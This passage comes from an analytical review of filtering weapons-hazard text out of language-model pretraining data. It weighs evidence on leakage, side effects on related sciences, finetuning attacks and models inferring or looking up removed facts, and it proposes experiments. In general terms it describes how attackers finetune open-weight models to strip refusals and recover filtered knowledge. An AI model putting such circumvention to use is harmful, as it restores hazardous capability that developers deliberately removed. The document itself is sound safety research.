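For specific facts, though, the curve may start flat. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on web text mixed with a small share of biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each one hundreds of times. Loss on Spanish stories could start falling much sooner, because every story contains common words and grammar that a model can learn from a few examples. Weapons-relevant knowledge probably includes both general familiarity with a technical field and particular facts, and a filter might suppress the facts while leaving much of the familiarity.

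The share of target text missed may also be the wrong quantity to track. Missing 1% of the Spanish stories left about 7 million tokens of Spanish, or 1.5% of the model's training data. If 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus were hazardous and the filter missed 2% of that, the model would train on 200 million hazardous tokens. That is nearly 30 times as many, but only 0.002% of its training data. As with toxic text, it isn't clear whether the number of examples or their share of the data matters more, so this filter could leak far more than the Spanish one or far less.

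The evidence on model size is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but warned that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues shared this worry, citing data-poisoning research in which the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. Planted documents are designed to change behaviour, so documents that a filter misses may well have less effect.

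A model may also need very little target text if it gets that text at the end of training. In *DETER*, a document filter removed the most medical fifth of the training corpus for a model with about a billion parameters. Finetuning on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to bring the model's loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level. It took 230,000 tokens after token filtering, and about 2 million after training the model to predict medical text badly. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one on exam questions after about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The models and subjects differed, but part of the reason may be that a model can learn the style of medical papers much faster than their content.

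The curve does not cover the errors that probably matter most for a real hazard filter. Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, and Shilov and colleagues hid randomly chosen Spanish stories, so the missed text was representative of the subject. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document, which could leave a model's knowledge of one topic almost intact while barely affecting its average score on a broad test.

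## Which earlier results carry over to weapons-hazard filters

In experiments so far, models trained without toxic text were sometimes harder to make safe afterwards, while models trained without text on biological threats stayed less knowledgeable than an unfiltered model throughout a long attack. If the explanation O'Brien and colleagues proposed for this difference is right, the earlier toxicity results are a good guide to only some questions about weapons-hazard filters.

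### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning knowledge but not from developing propensities. By knowledge they mean precise facts, such as those in science and engineering, that a model learns from a small part of its training data. If a filter removes the few documents that contain a fact, the model has nowhere else to learn it. Their examples of propensities are writing toxic text, trying to comply with harmful requests and following a set of principles. None of these requires precise information. For example, a model can insult someone with words it learned from novels, or agree to give instructions for something it knows nothing about.

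Li et al. and Maini et al. had suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. applied that idea to propensities but not to knowledge.

Their main evidence is the contrast between two sets of models. Their own filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of training on papers about biological threats. When they finetuned Maini and colleagues' models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for about 1,200 steps, the filtered model resisted the change only slightly better than the unfiltered one. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who kept unwanted capabilities out of models with up to 500 million parameters by controlling what they learned from. Rathi and Radford's later experiments also fit the proposal, since their filtered models took longer to relearn medicine than a model whose developer had tried to remove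 medical knowledge after pretraining.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on "broad domains of knowledge" than on narrower behaviours. Both this description and the earlier one, precise facts in a few documents, fit the same experiment. The filter removed precise facts by removing a whole domain, flagging about 8% of the corpus. So the evidence supports removing a field that contains many dangerous facts. It doesn't show that a filter can remove one dangerous procedure and keep the rest of the field, which is what most developers would prefer.

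### Where the proposal is weak

O'Brien and colleagues, who call their hypothesis speculation, formed it to reconcile results they already had, so those results can't also test it. The two sets of models also differed in much more than the type of content removed. The models in the propensity tests had 1.7 billion parameters and instruction finetuning, and they answered requests in prose. Those in the knowledge tests had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction finetuning, and they mostly chose among four answers. Any of these differences could have affected how well the filtering held up.

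The propensity test measured some knowledge as well as willingness to help, because the judge graded each answer on whether it refused and on how correct and specific it was. A model that agreed to help and then wrote nonsense would have got a low score.

Rathi and Radford's point about vocabulary suggests a rival explanation, since a filter can keep medical vocabulary from a model but not the vocabulary of abuse. The two explanations make different predictions about dangerous knowledge that people can express in ordinary language, such as how past attackers organised themselves or which practical mistakes ruin an experiment. Filtering should work as well on such knowledge as on viral genetics if precision is what matters, but less well if vocabulary is. Researchers could look for this difference in existing models, because one of the six categories in the biology part of WMDP covers historical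 and practical knowledge. They would need more questions, though, because the 868 left after removing the guessable ones average about 145 per category, which gives each category's score a standard error of about four points.

A larger difficulty is that helping someone build a weapon takes both knowledge and willingness. If a model complies with a share $w$ of dangerous requests, and a share $k$ of those answers are correct, then

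$$\text{share of requests that get useful help} = w \times k$$

A filter could lower $k$ and raise $w$ at the same time. Suppose it cuts $k$ by a third and $w$ rises from 38.8% to 43.8%, as compliance did between Maini and colleagues' unfiltered and filtered models. Useful help would then fall by about a quarter. This example combines figures from unrelated models, so it only illustrates how the two effects interact. Both effects matter if the developer keeps control of the model. If the developer releases the weights, an attacker can finetune the model until it nearly always complies, so $w$ is close to 1 with or without the filter and only $k$ matters.

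Researchers could test the proposal by training four versions of one model: one with no filter, one with a hazard filter, one with a filter for toxic and harmful requests, and one with both. They would give all four the same refusal training and attacks, then score willingness and correctness separately. If the proposal is right, the hazard filter would durably lower correctness, while the filter for toxic and harmful requests would have little effect on willingness.

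### Prediction 1: classifier rankings will not match model rankings

In *DataComp-LM*, the classifier that agreed best with human judgements of quality selected worse training data than several simpler ones. The same could happen with hazard filters, because their scores measure whether a document belongs to a class, not how much a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some of the text their own classifier flags may teach a model little, and that some text makes a model better at medicine without containing any medical knowledge. *DETER* similarly criticises more elaborate selection methods because they still only estimate what the finished model will have learned.

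The results from real hazard filters seem to agree with the earlier results, but neither is a good test. When Chen and colleagues added their highest-F1 classifier to a working filter, the filter stopped working, but they didn't report the F1 of the combination. O'Brien and colleagues found that their more precise two-stage filter removed no more knowledge than a crude blocklist, which we should expect if the model's knowledge depends mainly on the filter's recall.

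There is also good evidence against the prediction. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters in Reflection's comparison of its own two quality classifiers and in Rathi and Radford's comparison of six medical ones. In both comparisons, the classifiers learned from the same labels. O'Brien and colleagues also expect better classification to help, and call it a tractable engineering problem. So the prediction probably holds only when the classifiers learned from different labels or remove different amounts of text. That case is still important because developers face it when they choose between a blocklist, a prompted model and a finetuned classifier.

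Researchers could test this by training classifiers of three different accuracies on each of three sources of labels, such as expert-labelled papers, model-written answers and a written policy. All nine classifiers would remove the same share of the corpus, and researchers would train several models on each filtered version. If the narrower prediction is right, accuracy would predict how the models rank within each source of labels but not across sources. The existing test, with 868 questions, is too small for this. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points, treating their answers as independent. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 4,500 questions, and variation between training runs would add more uncertainty. Training models of the size O'Brien and colleagues used would also be expensive, as their pretraining runs came under a compute contract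 worth $476,000.

### Prediction 2: filtered models will recognise hazardous content less well

Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters made models worse at identifying toxic text. If weapons-hazard filters similarly make models worse at identifying hazardous text, a filtered model might fail to recognize requests it should refuse and would be poor at moderating content.

Recognising a hazard takes less technical knowledge than producing one. Someone who knows no chemistry can tell that a request for help making nerve gas is dangerous. To recognise the danger, a model needs to know roughly what a substance or organism is and why people worry about it, which it can learn from news stories and encyclopaedias. It needs technical detail to give useful help. A filter that removed only technical documents might therefore leave the model able to recognise dangerous requests but without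 the detail needed to help with them.

Existing filters aren't that selective. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter, for example, removed an exercise in summarising a popular article about Ebola and other deadly viruses. A model can learn from this kind of text that a virus is dangerous, but not how to work with it.

Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested recognition, so the closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford's probes, and it is mixed. The filtered models recognised medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models were much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford concluded that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

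This suggests that a developer could train a token-filtered model to refuse all requests about dangerous viruses. Training it to help a vaccine researcher but refuse an attacker would probably be harder.

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising hazardous text, the harm would be greatest when the user supplies that text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information from a biology abstract in their prompt nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A model that could follow a hazardous document without recognising the hazard would lose a reason to refuse but keep much of its ability to help. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but that method needs examples of the unwanted text, so the developer would have to keep the removed documents and train on them later under controlled conditions.

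A useful experiment would give filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training, then test them on pairs of requests about the same organism. One request in each pair would be legitimate, and the other would stand in for a dangerous one. Half the requests would come with a relevant document. If the filtered model refused both requests in a pair, or neither, the most important part of the prediction would be right. None of this applies to a developer who uses a separate, unfiltered model as the moderator.

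### Prediction 3: side effects will differ by field

Longpre and colleagues' quality filters improved performance on some kinds of question and reduced it on others, but the average score hid the difference. A hazard filter's mistakes should be easier to predict. It is most likely to remove harmless documents that resemble its target, so the model should do worse on closely related biology and chemistry.

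This prediction has the best support of the five. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when the filter was too strict. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced their models' ability in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. The table uses *DETER*'s figures for a model with about a billion parameters to show how much worse each version predicted the correct answers to questions than an unfiltered model did. Higher numbers mean more ability lost.

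| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine (the target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filter | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filter, then unlearning | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Document filter, with suppression during pretraining | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Unlearning here means a procedure applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal representations of medical text. Suppression means taking an occasional training step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. With the document filter alone, the loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine, and general subjects barely changed. A developer who checked only general subjects would have thought the filter had no side effects. But the filter removed a fifth of the corpus, so a narrower weapons filter should do less damage.

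O'Brien and colleagues saw little damage, but their tests of side effects left out virology and medical genetics. They scored high-school and college biology separately from the other MMLU subjects, and excluded these two from both groups because they overlap with what WMDP covers. The exclusion makes sense if the filter is meant to remove that knowledge, but virology is also where a legitimate user would notice the filter first. The documents it removed from the annealing data include a paper on possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a paper on hepatitis B and an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics.

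Some side effects may depend on a text's language rather than its subject. The filter also removed a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suspected that their classifier, trained only on English, was misjudging text in other languages. Similarly, the C4 blocklist removed African American English far more often than White-aligned English. If the problem is general, a hazard filter could make a model worse in languages that the developer never tests.

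A proper check would score filtered models in several languages and field by field, from virology and toxicology to ecology and organic chemistry. It would also need a control model trained after removing the same number of biology documents at random. If the filtered model did no worse than the control in immunology, for example, any drop in its immunology score would be due to the loss of biology text in general, not the filter's particular mistakes.

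### Prediction 4: stricter thresholds will not always bring further gains

Gao's models got better and then worse as his quality filter became stricter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that language models can do best with no filter. It also describes earlier work that derived the best threshold from the amount of compute and concluded that developers with a lot of compute should filter less aggressively.

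These results don't transfer directly, because quality filters are meant to make a model more able, while hazard filters are meant to make it less able in one area. A quality filter that is too strict removes text that the model needed. Lowering a hazard filter's threshold can only remove more of the dangerous text, so it should rarely increase dangerous knowledge. We should expect each further reduction to remove less of the model's dangerous knowledge but more useful text.

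Stricter filtering mostly had diminishing returns in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their extra weak filter removed under 1% of the pretraining documents but reduced knowledge roughly 60% as much as the blocklist did. By that estimate, removing each of those documents reduced knowledge about twelve times as much as removing each further document that only the blocklist caught. The dropoff was sharper in Shilov and colleagues' work on Wikipedia, where a stricter filter hardly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but badly damaged its knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

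In the experiments with deliberate labelling errors, however, the first few misses did a disproportionate amount of harm, which suggests that the last gains in a filter's recall are the most valuable. This is compatible with the earlier finding because classifiers are most confident about documents full of relevant material, and removing those gives a large benefit while discarding little else. The remaining hazardous text is scattered through documents that look harmless. Removing all of it might bring another large benefit, but lowering the same classifier's threshold far enough to do so would also discard a huge amount of ordinary science.

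If this is right, a developer who wants to remove more hazardous knowledge should look for a better method before choosing a stricter threshold. One option is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently led to a smaller loss of biology ability than document filtering. Another option is to confine the knowledge to parameters that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues report that less of the target knowledge leaked into the remaining parameters in larger models.

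Nobody has published the corresponding threshold sweep for a weapons filter at several model sizes. It would take one classifier, perhaps six thresholds and three model sizes, with each model tested on dangerous knowledge and nearby science. The prediction would be wrong if dangerous knowledge kept falling steadily as the threshold dropped, without a growing loss in the nearby fields.

### Prediction 5: later training can change the verdict

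In Li and colleagues' work, the model that was more toxic after pretraining was less toxic after detoxification. Similar reversals should be possible with hazard filters, since nearly every released model gets more training after pretraining, and anyone can train an open-weight model further.

Finetuning has sometimes reversed which defence looks stronger, but so far the reversals have favoured filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions than any filter did before finetuning, but not after. *DETER* found a similar reversal between two methods that both build on a document filter. In the table above, unlearning after pretraining damaged medical ability more than suppression during pretraining did. But after finetuning on about 150,000 tokens of medical papers, the model with unlearning predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered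 model did. The model with suppression needed about 2.1 million tokens, so a developer who tested the models only before finetuning would have chosen the weaker defence.

Researchers disagree about how well document filtering alone resists finetuning. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after pretraining. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much finetuning as undoing unlearning, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much. Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which may explain part of the gap. *DETER* gives another reason to look at both measures, because in a longer attack, the model with suppression was still worse than the filtered model at medical questions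 well after it had caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting papers.

The evidence covers ordinary post-training less well than deliberate attacks. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' main experiments had no instruction finetuning. Developers now put a lot of specialised material into the later stages of training, and some of it may bring back what the filter removed. The annealing data in these experiments included small sets of science questions and answers, and most of the documents that the researchers saw the filter remove from those sets contained biology related to its target. The knowledge could also return if a developer filters the pretraining corpus but uses an unfiltered model to write later training data.

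Researchers could answer this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same full post-training, including reasoning and tool use, and testing both after every stage. They should report the share of questions answered correctly as well as prediction loss, and measure willingness to answer separately from knowledge. If ordinary post-training closed the gap in dangerous knowledge, tests on base models would have been misleading about hazards, as they were about toxicity.

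### Models that can infer what is missing

Sceptics think all these results hold only for weak models. People used general science and experiments to discover the facts that a hazard filter removes, so a model that knows enough physics, chemistry and biology might work them out again. The remaining corpus also contains hints in news reports, fiction and papers on related subjects. On this view, the only way to stop a very capable model from reconstructing the facts is to damage its knowledge of general science or its ability to reason.

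Rathi and Radford give an example of how little text a model may need to learn a skill. GPT-2's training documents were in English, with occasional snippets of French, yet its developers could get it to write basic French with the right prompt.

The filtered models' low scores are some evidence against the sceptics, because those models kept most of their other biology knowledge and still couldn't answer many of the questions. But the tests gave them almost no chance to infer anything. The cloze test, for instance, didn't let them reason before answering. On the 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, the filtered models scored 49% and 57%, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. They could still often tell which listed answer was plausible, but producing the answer without a list would be much harder.

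Whether inference is a serious threat depends on how many details a person needs and how reliably the model can supply them. Suppose a procedure has ten details that all have to be right, and the model infers each one independently. If it gets each detail right 70% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right about 3% of the time. At 95% per detail, it gets the whole procedure right about 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a filter could work well on one generation of models and fail on a later one, even if the filter's document scores stay the same. The model's errors would also matter less if someone could test each step and report back.

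Researchers could test this on a harmless subject such as medicine. They could let filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes reason for longer and longer before answering. The sceptics would be right if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models shrank as reasoning time and model size increased. O'Brien and colleagues list larger filtered models and scaling trends as future work.

### Models that can look it up

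The other objection is that even a model that isn't clever can find the missing facts with a search tool, because filtering the training data does not remove them from the web. Sceptics add that a developer would need monitoring or refusal training to stop the model from using what it finds. They argue that those safeguards, if they work, should also stop it from using what it learned in training, which would make filtering redundant.

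O'Brien and colleagues accept that retrieval is a weakness, but argue that the model adds little when a person could find the same information using the search tool alone. This is convincing when the answer is on one readable page, but less so when the sources are scattered, highly technical or in another language, because a model could then save a novice a great deal of work.

Their experiment doesn't show how useful a filtered model would be in such cases. They designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The filtered models' success shows that they could read, but understanding a long technical paper also takes background knowledge, which a filtered model may lack. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models would repeat medical terms from a prompt but almost always misused them. Those models were small, so a larger one might do better.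 A good test would use full papers and questions that even an attentive non-expert gets wrong.

The objection that filtering is redundant is weakest for open-weight models. Anyone running such a model can leave out the monitoring and finetune away the refusals, so the model's lack of hazardous knowledge is one of the few protections left. For models that stay under the developer's control, O'Brien and colleagues argue that safeguards such as input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack. They also point out that if a model still can't help after determined attempts to extract the knowledge, that is better evidence of safety than a record of refusals. This argument covers only the model by itself, so if the model has a search tool, the developer has to test the two together.

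Finally, sceptics say that a narrow filter leaves a model with too much dangerous ability and that a broad one removes too much useful science. Supporters answer that a developer can replace the removed documents with safe ones from the same field, as O'Brien and colleagues did during annealing. They also suggest giving most people the filtered model and training a copy on the removed text for scientists who register and pass checks. This should work if filtered models can catch up once they see the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after about 300 million tokens, which is reassuring about attackers but suggests that the scientists' version would need much more training.
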